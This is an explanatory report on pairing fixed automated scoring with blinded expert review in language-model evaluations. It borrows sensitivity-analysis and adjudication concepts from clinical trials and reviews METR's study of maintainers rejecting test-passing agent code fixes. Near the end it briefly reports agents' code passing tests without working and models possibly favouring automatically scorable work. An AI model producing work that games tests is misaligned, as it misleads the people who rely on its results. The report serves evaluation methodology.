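# Blinded human review as a sensitivity analysis alongside deterministic scoring

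## How a study combines a fixed scoring rule with blinded review

Researchers who evaluate language models usually want to know how often a system does something specific, such as solving a programming task, choosing the right answer, or making a claim that its operator has forbidden. A single study can produce thousands of outputs, and either a program with fixed rules or people who read the text can score them. Blinded human review alongside deterministic scoring uses both. The program scores every output, and its count gives the main result. Experts then read some of the outputs without knowing which version of the system wrote them, and the researchers check whether the main result still holds when they use the experts' labels.

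The main advantage of scoring with a program is that it can handle many responses. The AI company Anthropic advises teams in its developer documentation to prefer many questions with automated grading over a few graded by hand, even if the automated grades are somewhat less informative. Human reading quickly gets expensive. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a test of how careful models are about cause and effect, gives cost and time as the reason for not hand-scoring all of its 480 responses. A program with fixed rules also gives the same result for the same text every time, so anyone with the outputs and the code can reproduce the count, but it can't account for what the text means.

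### What the scorer does

A deterministic scorer is a program that applies fixed rules and always reaches the same verdict on the same output. For code, it can be a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the model's function on chosen inputs. If the task is to sort a list, one test might give the function 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. The output counts as a success only if every test passes.

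For multiple-choice questions, a program extracts the letter of the model's final answer and compares it with an answer key. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model changes its safety scores, uses this method for three of its benchmarks, which supply 80.7% of its observations.

A pattern search looks for particular strings of text. If a bank forbids its chatbot to promise customers a guaranteed return, for example, the scorer might flag every output in which "guaranteed" appears within three words of "return" or "profit". (A flagged output is one the scorer marks as showing the behaviour being counted, or as doubtful.) The scorer would flag "No honest adviser can offer you a guaranteed return", which is a false positive because the sentence denies the claim. "You will earn 8% a year whatever the markets do" makes the forbidden promise in other words,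 so the scorer would miss it, producing a false negative.

Researchers measure such errors by comparing the scorer's results with reference labels, which usually come from an expert and may also be wrong. Recall is the share of true cases that the scorer flags. If 50 outputs contain the promise and the scorer flags 40 of them, recall is 80%. (Medical writers call this "sensitivity", but this report uses "recall" to avoid confusion with "sensitivity analysis".) The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that the scorer flags. The error is differential when these rates differ between the versions of the system being compared.

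Pattern searches can fail badly even after repair. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a study of whether a model settles on an answer before it reasons, first used a scorer built from regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The researchers tested it on 32 cases designed to make it fail, made six general fixes, and tested it on 32 fresh cases. It got 62.5% of the fresh cases wrong in some respect. Of the 44 errors, 43 were missed commitments and one was a false positive. The sample is small and doesn't represent ordinary outputs, but the imbalance is to be expected because people can word a commitment in far more ways than a list of patterns can cover.

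The researchers dropped that scorer and used a language model as judge. A model judge is not a deterministic scorer in the sense used above, because nobody can read its rules. This is true even when its labels are consistent, as they were here in 8 of 8 repeats. Human review works in much the same way for both, so studies with model judges are still useful examples.

### An imagined study

Suppose the bank wants to replace its chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The new prompt is friendlier, and the compliance team worries that friendlier answers will contain more promises. Researchers randomly assign 2,000 customer questions to two arms, the conditions that the study compares. The chatbot answers 1,000 questions with the old prompt in arm A and 1,000 with the new prompt in arm B. The pattern search for guaranteed returns scores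 all 2,000 answers.

### Terms from clinical trials

AI evaluation has little settled vocabulary for this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments on draft guidance until March 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Drug researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where medicines regulators and industry agree on common standards, has a guideline on trial statistics, E9, and an addendum, E9(R1). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues both as guidance. Their definitions also apply well to chatbot evaluation, although neither document is binding there.

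The primary endpoint is the one outcome that a study's main conclusion rests on, and it is named before the data are in. In its 1998 text of E9, FDA describes it as the variable that can give the most relevant and convincing evidence on the trial's main objective, and advises that there should generally be only one. The protocol, the study's written plan, must define it precisely.

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) builds it from several attributes, of which the endpoint is one. For the bank they look like this:

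| Attribute | In the imagined study |
|---|---|
| Treatment conditions | Old system prompt (arm A), new system prompt (arm B) |
| Population | Questions of the kind that customers put to the chatbot |
| Variable, or endpoint | Whether an output promises a guaranteed return |
| Population-level summary | Share of outputs with the promise in arm B, minus the share in arm A |

The addendum also discusses at length events after treatment starts that make a measurement harder to interpret, such as a patient switching drugs. The closest equivalent here is an output cut off at the length limit, and the researchers should decide beforehand how to count it.

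The pattern search appears nowhere in the table. It belongs to the method of estimation, which FDA keeps apart from the target.

A sensitivity analysis re-analyzes the same estimand under different assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds. In the bank's case, it tests the assumption that the scorer's verdicts stand in well enough for actual promises. A supplementary analysis gives further insight into the effect, and FDA generally gives it less weight in interpreting the result. *Conventional partial pancreatoduodenectomy versus an extended pancreatoduodenectomy (triangle operation)*, a surgical trial protocol, lists a planned re-estimate of the primary estimand with a simpler statistical model as a sensitivity analysis. It lists as supplementary a planned rerun of the comparison on only those patients without major departures from the protocol, which changes whom the result describes.

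Trial statisticians still disagree about what "supplementary analysis" means. *Principles and recommendations for incorporating estimands into clinical study protocol templates* (Lynggaard, Bell and colleagues, 2022) points out that E9(R1) leaves open which estimand a supplementary analysis targets. It classifies an analysis as sensitivity if it targets the same estimand as the main analysis and as supplementary if it targets a different one. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) lists three interpretations still in use, one of which allows a supplementary analysis to use a different method for the same estimand, and asks ICH to clarify. The disagreement matters less for the design discussed here, because E9(R1) is explicit that a sensitivity analysis targets the same estimand as the main analysis.

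Blinded expert review is a sensitivity analysis if it targets the same estimand as the scoring rule. This means the experts apply the rule's own definition, such as whether an output promises a guaranteed return, but more accurately than the rule can. If they judge something else, such as whether the advice is good, the review is a supplementary analysis, even if it is reported as a sensitivity analysis.

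METR's *Research Update* (2025) is a real example of human review that assesses something different from the scoring rule. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared agents' scores on test cases with a manual judgement of whether the code was fit to merge into the project without substantial extra work. The reviewers looked for five kinds of failure: missing core functionality, thin testing, missing documentation, formatting problems and other quality problems. Only core functionality comes close to what the tests measure. If reviewers recorded that item alone, using the tests' own standard of correctness, their judgements could serve as a sensitivity analysis of the test scores. Judgements of mergeability can't, because a low mergeability rate gives no reason to think that the tests miscounted, though it may well be the more useful fact about the agent.

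Small shifts in definition are harder to classify. *Estimation of treatment effects in short‐term depression studies* holds that changing any single attribute, including the variable, creates a different estimand. Morris, Kahan and White (2014), in *Choosing sensitivity analyses for randomised trials*, are less strict. They give the example of an antifungal trial with a five-part outcome. One part, "fever resolution", proved hard to define, so the investigators reran the analysis under alternative definitions. Morris and colleagues accept this as a sensitivity analysis because the question stayed the same and nobody could be certain which definition was right.

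A study can avoid most of this trouble by defining its endpoint carefully. If the bank's protocol defined the endpoint as "the pattern search flags the output", the program would be right by definition, and an expert who disagreed with it would be measuring something else. With the endpoint "the output promises a guaranteed return", the pattern search and an expert's reading are both fallible ways of measuring it. The experts also need the same written definition that the rules encode, because asking them whether an output is "misleading about risk" would change the estimand again.

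### The steps in order

1. Freeze the scorer and the analysis. Before the study runs, the researchers fix the scoring rules, the endpoint, the statistical method, the plan for choosing outputs to review and the reviewers' instructions, and they deposit a dated copy. All tuning of the scorer happens earlier, on other outputs. In *Committed Before Reasoning* the researchers had even registered the failure rate, 15%, above which they would reject their scorer, which left them no room to talk themselves into keeping it. FDA warns that redefining the primary endpoint after unblinding "will almost always be unacceptable", since no one can easily assess the bias this brings in.

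2. Run the study. The chatbot answers all 2,000 questions. The researchers store each output under a random identifier and keep the key that links identifiers to arms in a separate file.

3. Score everything. The pattern search flags 100 of the 1,000 outputs in arm A and 140 of the 1,000 in arm B. That is 10.0% against 14.0%, a difference of 4.0 percentage points. If the outputs are independent of one another, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that the data fit comfortably) runs from about 1.2 to 6.8 points. This interval covers only the luck of the draw in questions and answers. It makes no allowance for a scorer that misreads them.

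4. Draw the review set. In this design the experts read the flagged outputs, 240 of them, and an audit sample of the other 1,760. An audit sample is a set of outputs drawn at random with known probabilities, so that each one can stand for a known number of outputs that nobody read. The flagged outputs can expose false positives, and only the unflagged ones can expose missed promises. Morris and colleagues insist that a sensitivity analysis must be capable of reaching a different conclusion from the primary one, and a badly chosen review set can rule that out in advance. The human check in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* covered 50 responses, all from one model in one condition. The paper concedes that such a check can't fully vouch for the scores in the other conditions.

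5. Hide the arm and the verdict. Blinding means keeping from reviewers whatever could sway them, which may be the arm, the model, the hypothesis or the scorer's verdict. "Blinded" alone is therefore too vague. The 50 responses just mentioned reached their reviewer with the score column hidden, but the reviewer was the paper's author and they all came from one condition, so the check was blind to the verdict and not to the arm. Hiding the arm can take some work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* the researchers gave responses random identifiers and stripped out traces of the surrounding software and of the model's identity before a model judge scored them. They treated blinding as unnecessary for the answer-key scores, reasonably enough, since a fixed rule has no expectations to act on. For the bank, someone outside the review team removes any wording that echoes either prompt and shuffles flagged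 and unflagged outputs together. Many studies are silent on all this. *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2024) covers 142 studies, of which 41 explicitly mentioned blinded evaluation and 20 used unblinded evaluation, leaving 81 in neither group.

6. Collect the labels. Each reviewer applies the written definition to each output, alone. Two reviewers per output let the researchers measure agreement, for which Cohen's kappa is a common statistic. It is $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. One means perfect agreement and zero means chance level. If two reviewers each find the promise in 10% of outputs and agree on 90% of them, that sounds excellent, but chance alone would give 82%, and kappa is only 0.44. One reviewer per output is cheaper.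 For *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, three people graded all 396 runs blind to the automated score, one person to a run. That bought complete coverage, at the price of any measure of how far the graders agreed with one another on the same run.

7. Settle the disagreements. Where two reviewers differ, a third expert, who is also blind to the arm and the verdict, decides, or the two talk it through under rules fixed in step 1. This is adjudication, and it leaves every reviewed output with one reference label. The researchers keep the original labels as well, because agreement after a discussion says little about how clear the outputs were.

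8. Unblind. Once the labels are final, the researchers join them to the key. In the words of E9, the blind should last "until all such opportunities for bias have passed". (Readers who go to E9 itself should know that FDA uses "blind review" there for something else, the checking of trial data before anyone breaks the blind.)

9. Recompute the result. The reference labels replace the scorer's verdicts, the audit sample counts for the outputs it represents, and everything else stays as it was. FDA cautions against changing several aspects of an analysis at once, since nobody can then tell which change moved the answer. The researchers can also work backwards and ask how wrong the scorer would have to be. Trial statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis. In the Alzheimer's trials that *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes, it means adding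 penalties to the values filled in for missing data until the conclusion would change. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), whose raters are language models and not people, applies the idea to labels, and counts the fewest changes among 600 labels that would erase the direction of a difference. For the bank, if the scorer missed nothing, the gap would close once arm B had 40 more false positives than arm A.

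10. Report both results. FDA asks for the main, sensitivity and supplementary analyses together, each with a note on whether the researchers planned it in advance, added it while still blind, or thought of it afterwards. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT reporting standard, recommends at least an effect size and its precision for every sensitivity analysis, and suggests one table that sets out all the results beside their assumptions.

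### Which result to believe

At the end of step 10 the bank has two estimates of the same quantity, and they may disagree. Morris and colleagues set a further condition, that there must be real doubt about which estimate to believe. If one would always be believed over the other, it should have been the primary analysis, and the other should not have been run. People disagree about whether a pattern search and a panel of experts meet that condition, and there are three views of what the review is for. The first is that the frozen score should remain the primary result and the review should check whether its conclusion holds. The second is that the experts' labels are the better measurement and should be the primary result. The third is that the study should combine the scores on all the outputs with the labels on some of them into a single corrected estimate.

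## The case for keeping the fixed score as the primary endpoint

The main argument for keeping the fixed score primary is that all the scoring decisions, such as what counts as promising a guaranteed return, are written into the code before the first result comes in. Experts on a panel still make some of those decisions while they read. This argument doesn't require the fixed score to be better than an expert's reading.

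A program's speed and reproducibility also support keeping the fixed score as the primary endpoint. Two experts who each spend three minutes on an answer would need a combined 200 hours to review the bank's 2,000 answers, which the pattern search scores in seconds. Because the program scores every answer, the result doesn't depend on which answers someone chose to read.

### Choices that stay open in a review

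Suppose two experts read the bank's 240 flagged outputs. In arm A, both find a promise in 70 outputs and they split on another 10. In arm B, both find one in 75 and they split on 45, because the friendlier prompt produces many warm, half-committal sentences such as "you should do very nicely out of this". If one expert's yes is enough, the counts are 80 and 120, a gap of 4.0 percentage points. If both must say yes, the counts are 70 and 75, a gap of 0.5 points. Both rules are defensible, so a researcher who picks one after seeing the two gaps is choosing the conclusion, possibly in good faith.

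The researchers also choose how many experts read each output, who counts as an expert, how the rubric treats a hedged promise, whether to drop outputs that stop mid-sentence, and whether to replace a reviewer who keeps disagreeing with the others. If these five choices and the tie-breaking rule each had only two reasonable settings, the same outputs could be reviewed in 64 ways. The researchers have no agreed standard to follow, either. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) describes many methods in use and little consensus on which is best. Its questions include how many assessors a trial should use and whether they should see every outcome or only the suspected events.

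Morris and colleagues give two reasons for specifying an analysis before the data arrive. It keeps researchers from picking their favourite result, and methods chosen by looking at the trial's own data have proved unreliable in several settings, a problem that affects honest researchers too.

Researchers can also freeze a review in advance, and step 1 of the design has them do that with the reviewers' instructions. This removes most of the 64 possibilities, but it can't remove all discretion, because nobody can specify in advance how an expert will interpret a half-promise after hours of reviewing. Compliance is also harder to check. An outsider who doubts the automatic count can rerun the code, but one who doubts that the bank followed its adjudication rules has to trust the bank or hire new experts, whose labels will differ somewhat from the originals.

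Cancer trials suggest that studies with two readings of one outcome often don't report both. Many of these trials measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. Doctors at the patient's hospital read the scans, and in some trials a central team reads them again. In *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023) looked for trials with both readings in which doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug. Of 149 reports where both groups had assessed progression, only 92 gave both results. For tumour response, 74 of 136 reports did. The researchers sent 121 emails asking the trials' authors for details, received 15 answers, and got enough information from one.

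They treat this as a sign of possible selective reporting, though lack of space or habit could also explain a missing result. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology*, a survey of 237 cancer trials, found a similar pattern. The reports of 50 trials didn't state whether the assessors were local or central, or whether they were blinded. Trials that met their significance criterion had about three times the odds of giving this information. Readers can't tell from these figures how many teams, if any, chose the reading that suited them. If the protocol names a fixed score as the primary endpoint, readers at least know which number to look for. Researchers could still leave out an unfavorable review that was only a sensitivity analysis, so the protocol should commit them to publishing that too.

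### A review that never took place

A study that makes human labels its primary endpoint also depends on reviewers to supply them. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model predicts a person's interview answers better if it drafts several and merges them. The model received a written memory of about 100 words on what the person had said earlier in the interview and predicted the reply to a later question. It either answered once or wrote three answers, which a further call fused into a new one. A second model graded each prediction against the real reply from 0 to 3, and the researchers rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1.

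The primary endpoint was the fused score minus the single-answer score, over 1,768 questions put to 188 people. Fusion was slightly worse, by 0.0123 (95% confidence interval 0.0056 to 0.0189). The two methods tied on 1,472 of the questions.

The researchers planned a blinded human check. Before any automatic scores existed, they fixed a rule that picked one question per person by its hash, a scrambled number computed from the question's identifier, so that nobody could select convenient cases. Two raters would independently grade eight outputs for each question without knowing the method or the automatic score. Merging identical texts left 1,244 items per rater, or 2,488 ratings in total, which would take about 83 hours at two minutes each. The team had no confirmed raters when it submitted the paper, and it collected no ratings.

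If the human grades had been the primary endpoint, the study would have had no main result, because those grades were missing. The team instead reported the automatic result as planned and said that no human had validated it. But the scorer was a model judge with a frozen prompt, and a judge from another vendor measured a loss only about half to three fifths as large. The researchers also accept that the two judges may share stylistic preferences that people don't. Keeping the automatic score as the primary endpoint gave the study a result to publish, but without the human grades the team lacked a planned check on whether that result was right.

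The second judge's results also show how a small choice can change a result. When two methods produced identical text, the primary judge graded it once, under a rule from the original plan. The second judge graded the copies separately and sometimes gave them different grades. A fixed scoring rule gives identical text the same score, so the choice between grading once and grading separately would not have mattered. With separate grades, the difference was −0.0066, with an interval from −0.0138 to +0.0006, which includes zero. The researchers then applied the one-grade rule to the second judge as well and got −0.0074, with an interval from −0.0142 to −0.0006, which excludes zero. They published both results.

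The interviews in this study are private, so outsiders can recompute the statistics from the released scores but can't grade the answers again. A fixed scoring rule would have the same limit, because outsiders would need the answers to rerun it.

### Whether a blinded review qualifies as a sensitivity analysis

If the fixed score is primary, the blinded review is a way to test it. *A tutorial on sensitivity analyses in clinical trials* (Thabane, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2013) defines a sensitivity analysis as changing a method, model or assumption to see how far the result moves, and one type it lists is repeating the analysis with another definition of the outcome. A blinded review meets this definition because it changes how the study measures the outcome and keeps the rest. The tutorial also reports that few studies include sensitivity analyses. In the January 2012 issues of ten medical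 and health economics journals, 36 of the 135 articles with statistics reported one, as did only 3 of the 18 randomised trials.

Morris and colleagues wrote partly in response to the tutorial by Thabane and colleagues, and they are stricter about what counts as a sensitivity analysis. The tutorial suggests, for example, comparing an analysis of all patients as assigned with one that leaves out patients who broke the protocol. Morris and colleagues object that these analyses answer different questions, so a disagreement between their results is no cause for concern. A blinded review has to meet three conditions to count as a sensitivity analysis by their standard, and the last is difficult to meet.

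The review addresses the same question as the score as long as the experts apply the rule's own definition. The Copers trial, which Morris and colleagues approve of, comes close to the bank's case. It tests a course for people with chronic pain and averages three scores out of ten that patients give themselves. The investigators worried that some patients would read two of the scales backwards, so they planned a second analysis that reverses those two answers wherever a patient reports little disability on the first scale and a very bad outcome on another. This analysis keeps the same outcome and changes only the assumption that a recorded value means what it appears to mean. An expert who overrules a pattern search changes the same kind of assumption.

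To check that the review can reach a different conclusion, Morris and colleagues suggest inventing a dataset in which the two analyses disagree. In the bank's case, suppose every flag is correct, but the scorer missed 60 promises in arm A, where the chatbot tends to paraphrase, and 20 in arm B. Both arms then contain 160 promises, and the difference is gone. A second pattern search built from the same list of phrases couldn't produce that result, so its agreement with the first would not be evidence that the result is right. Morris and colleagues make the same point about a method for filling in missing data that shares all its assumptions with the primary analysis, and they compare taking comfort from the match to being reassured by running one analysis twice.

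Finally, there must be real doubt about which result to believe. If everyone would believe the experts over the score, the experts' labels should be the primary endpoint. Defenders of the score have two answers to this objection, but neither works for every study.

One reason to keep the fixed score as the primary endpoint is that expert review can produce more accurate labels but a less precise estimate. Suppose the experts read all the flagged outputs but only 100 unflagged ones from each arm. Arm A has 900 unflagged outputs, so each missed promise they find in that arm's sample counts as nine. If they confirm every flag and find two missed promises in arm A and none in arm B, those two sentences reduce the gap between the arms from 4.0 points to 2.2. It is reasonable to hesitate over a correction based on so few cases. Morris and colleagues allow a sensitivity analysis to have less statistical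 power than the primary one.

The other answer is feasibility. Morris and colleagues accept that the preferred analysis may sometimes be infeasible. Their example is a trial of mechanical chest compression in ambulances. Its main analysis allows for differences between ambulances but ignores crews and stations, because a model with all three might have required new methods and software. They expect such cases to be rare. An evaluation with 200,000 outputs is probably one of them. The bank's 2,000 outputs are a doubtful case, since two experts could read them all in 200 hours. If the bank can pay for that and trusts the experts, feasibility is not a good reason to keep the pattern search as primary.

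### What expert review has changed in clinical trials

In a trial with many hospitals, someone at each site first decides whether a patient has had an event such as a stroke. A central committee of experts often decides again from the records. In *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues (2016) examined whether this second decision changes the estimated effect of treatment. They collected randomised trials that reported the same subjective yes-or-no event as judged both on site and by a committee. For each trial, they divided the treatment's odds ratio (the odds of the event with the new treatment divided by the odds without it) based on the on-site assessments by the odds ratio based on the committee's. A result below 1 means that the new treatment looked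 better in the on-site assessments than in the committee's.

Across 47 trials with 275,078 patients, the pooled ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04), so on average it made no difference whose verdicts the analysis used.

Most of that average comes from 35 trials in which the on-site assessors were blinded to treatment, where the ratio was also 1.00. In the other 12, the assessors were unblinded. Two of these had a committee that judged events identified independently of the on-site assessors, and their ratio was 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12). In the remaining ten, the committee judged events that the unblinded assessors had identified, and the ratio was 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27). Both intervals include 1, but the three groups differed from one another by more than chance would easily explain (P = 0.03). The reviewers conclude that committees may matter most when on-site assessors are unblinded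 and misclassification is likely. This is encouraging for the fixed score up to a point, because expectations about either arm can't bias a program that reads only the output.

Assessors can disagree about many individual patients without changing a trial's overall result. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* reports on a stroke trial in nine European countries, where local and central assessors gave different disability ratings in 25.8% of cases. The trial's three treatments looked similarly neutral with either set of ratings, but the odds ratio for one of them, metoclopramide, was 0.73 (0.54 to 1.00) with local ratings and 0.84 (0.62 to 1.14) with central ones. A team that wanted a positive finding would have had a reason to choose the local ratings.

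In cancer research, an industry-sponsored working group pooled 27 phase III trials in 2011 and found a correlation of 0.947 between the treatment effects from local and central readings of progression. It found little evidence of systematic bias in the local readings. The correlation is limited evidence against bias, because it would be just as high if local readers favoured the new drug by the same proportion in every trial. Funada and colleagues measured this bias directly by comparing hazard ratios, which express how fast patients progress on the new drug relative to the old. Local hazard ratios were 0.95 times the central ones (0.91 to 0.98), so a central hazard ratio of 0.80 would correspond to about 0.76 from local readers. For tumour response, they found no difference on average. Their figures come only from trials that published both readings.

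Results like these led statisticians to ask whether a central team needs to read every scan. *An audit strategy for progression-free survival* (Dodd, Korn and colleagues, 2011) proposed central reading of a subset as an audit of the local result. Slides from the US National Academies compare this method with the working group's. Dodd's method requires the central readings of the subset to show, on their own, an effect that is statistically significant and large enough to matter. The working group's method compares how often local and central readings disagree in each arm, and treats a large difference between the arms as a sign of bias. *Model free audit methodology for bias evaluation of tumour progression in oncology* (Stone, Macpherson and colleagues) discusses a staged version, in which the central team reads a sample first and reads the rest only if the sample shows bias beyond a preset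 threshold. According to Citeline's *ODAC Backs Random Sample Audits Of Progression Events*, FDA's outside advisers on cancer drugs backed random-sample audits but wanted the agency to keep the option of a full review for some tumour types and study sizes.

The amount of reading an audit saves depends on the size of the effect. Dodd, Korn and colleagues (2013), in *An audit strategy for time-to-event outcomes measured with error*, applied their approach to five completed trials. In a trial of 722 patients with a very large effect (a hazard ratio of 0.48), an average audit of 28% of the data was enough and always confirmed the local result. The other trials had 209 to 737 patients and hazard ratios from 0.55 to 0.77, and needed audits of between 57% and 100%. The bank's interval extends down to 1.2 points, so a small audit may not be enough.

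### Where the medical comparison fails

The local assessor in all of these trials is a person. A hospital doctor and a central expert have similar training and often look at the same scans, so most of their disagreements are probably close calls. A pattern search makes mistakes that no doctor or compliance officer would make, such as flagging a sentence that denies the promise, and it repeats them whenever the wording recurs. If the new prompt leads the chatbot to use a phrase that isn't on the list, arm B's count misses every promise worded that way. The program isn't given the arm labels, but its errors can still differ between arms because the wording can. The Cochrane result of 1.00 for blinded assessors is therefore weak evidence about a list of text patterns.

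Medical trials also differ on which reading should be primary. According to *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, most stroke trials with central adjudication use the adjudicated outcome instead of the local reading in all later analyses. The cancer audits are a closer model for keeping the fixed score primary, since they keep the local reading as the main result and use experts to test it. Even so, two readings can agree about a comparison and still disagree about a rate. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*, a review of cancer trials without a control group, reports such a disagreement about rates. If the bank wants to tell its regulator that 14% of answers contain a forbidden promise, evidence about differences between arms won't support that figure.

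Text is easier to review than patients in one respect, because patients' scans may be missing. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports that the central review of this ovarian cancer trial left out 4% of the patients in each arm because it had no scan or radiology report for them. Scanning may also stop once the local doctor declares that a tumour has grown, so a central reader who disagrees has no later scans to check. The bank's experts can read exactly the text that the program scored, so missing evidence can't explain a disagreement between the experts and the program.

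### Freezing a mistake

The main objection to this view is that a reproducible score can repeat the same error every time. If the bank's pattern list lacks "you can't lose", every rerun will miss the phrase, and the researchers can't add it to the frozen list when they notice. The regular-expression scorer that failed in *Committed Before Reasoning* would have given the same wrong counts to anyone who reran it.

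Testing the scorer before the freeze, as in step 1, can catch some errors, especially if the test outputs come from both prompts. If researchers find an error later, they can still correct it in a second analysis, labelled as such and shown beside the original count, so that readers see both numbers and know which came first. Other people can also find a mistake in published code, whereas nobody can inspect the point at which an expert starts to call a hint a promise.

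Keeping the fixed score as the primary endpoint only works if the review can change what the study claims. A team that announces a significant primary result and leaves a contradictory review in an appendix misleads its readers, even if it followed its protocol. The protocol should therefore state beforehand what counts as disagreement and what happens then. The bank might commit to reporting that the new prompt produces more forbidden promises only if the gap is still above one point with the experts' labels. Dodd's audit includes such a condition, requiring the local result to hold up in the centrally read subset. Depositing the protocol with someone else also helps. Qin and colleagues kept cryptographic fingerprints of their own protocol files, which can reveal later changes, but they note that this isn't third-party registration.

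Freezing a scorer doesn't help if the researchers already know it is bad. If a pilot had shown the bank that its pattern search misses half of the promises, nobody would believe the search over the experts, even with a dated copy of the code. By Morris and colleagues' test, the experts' labels should then be the primary endpoint.

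## The case for making expert judgement the primary endpoint

The easiest reason to put the experts first is a scorer that everyone knows to be bad, but a wider argument for expert judgement holds even if the scorer makes no mistakes. Suppose the bank's pattern search flagged every promise of a guaranteed return and nothing else. The compliance team worries that friendlier answers will mislead customers, and a chatbot can mislead them without promising anything. A perfect count of promises would leave out "Most people who chose this fund wish they had put in more", but a compliance officer reading the answer would notice it.

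Supporters of expert endpoints argue that the primary endpoint should be as close as possible to what the study makes claims about. If the claim is that code is useful, a chatbot is safe or medical advice is sound, a fixed rule measures a proxy, whereas people who do that work can judge the claim more directly. Supporters can accept that asking experts whether an answer misleads customers changes the estimand. They object that the bank chose the wrong estimand to begin with, because it wanted one that a program could count.

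### Construct validity

This concern is usually called construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what the claim is about. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) trace the term to a 1955 paper on psychological tests by Cronbach and Meehl. Psychologists needed it because they can't measure depression directly. They can only infer it from people's answers to questions, so they have to show that the inference is sound.

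One of their examples is the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire. Researchers can check it by comparing its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses, or by comparing its questions with everything that counts as depression. A 1982 comparison of the second kind found that the questionnaire captured six of the nine official criteria, covered changes in sleep and eating only partly, and left out agitation. The bank's pattern search would do badly on a check like that, since a guaranteed return is only one of many things a chatbot can mislead a customer about.

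Of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years, 60% used benchmarks built from medical exams. These exams test the knowledge a doctor needs before practising, and decades of experience support their use with human candidates. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that a good score means the same for a language model.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. At least part of the score came from exact matching against a correct answer in 81.3% of them, and from human ratings in 13.0%. Exact matching is fine for some claims, such as those about arithmetic, so its popularity isn't a fault in itself. It is more worrying that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

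A proxy measure can also become less accurate with use. METR suggested in August 2025 that models may do better on work that a program can score, because developers now train them with automatically scored rewards. If that is right, a test score that tracked usefulness well a few years ago could overstate it today.

### METR's maintainer study

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem comes with a human-written fix, and a program runs tests to decide whether an AI agent's fix works. METR (2026) examined whether maintainers of such projects would accept the fixes that pass.

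The researchers recruited four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by agents running on five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. According to the published counts by model, 265 of these changes had passed the automated grader. The other 31 appear to be failing changes, which the researchers kept out of the main analysis.

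The researchers uploaded each change to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time, and asked the maintainers to review it much as they would any other. They mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. The researchers also told them that the changes had passed an automated grader, to make up for the lack of the usual automatic checks. For each change, a maintainer accepted it or asked for revisions, gave the main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

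The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human-written changes, all of which the projects had already merged. The researchers took this as a measure of the noise in the maintainers' decisions and adjusted for it:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{share of a model's changes that maintainers accept}}{0.68}$$

A model with 34% of its changes accepted therefore gets 50%. A change that fails the tests counts as rejected. The grader passes all the human-written changes, so the grader's scores need no adjustment.

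After the adjustment, the grader's pass rate averaged 24.2 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of the agents' changes and the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Based on these averages, the share is nearer 40% after the adjustment and 60% before it.

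The published error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68% itself. With only 47 changes, the true figure could plausibly be from about 55% to 80%, which would put the gap between 16 and 29 points. The gap would disappear only if the true figure were as low as 39%. The maintainers may also have recognised some human-written changes as ones their project had merged. If that made them more lenient, 68% is too high and the estimated gap is too wide. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept a change they should have turned down. To the extent that they do, fewer of the agents' changes are really mergeable and the gap is wider than 24 points.

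Much of the doubt about the human-written changes concerned finishing touches. The maintainers rated about 85% of these changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. By that lower bar, the agents' scores were still roughly half their scores from the grader.

The maintainers could reject a change because it didn't fix the problem or had bugs, broke other code, or was badly written or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons differed by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, but the maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests and didn't work. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, an area where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

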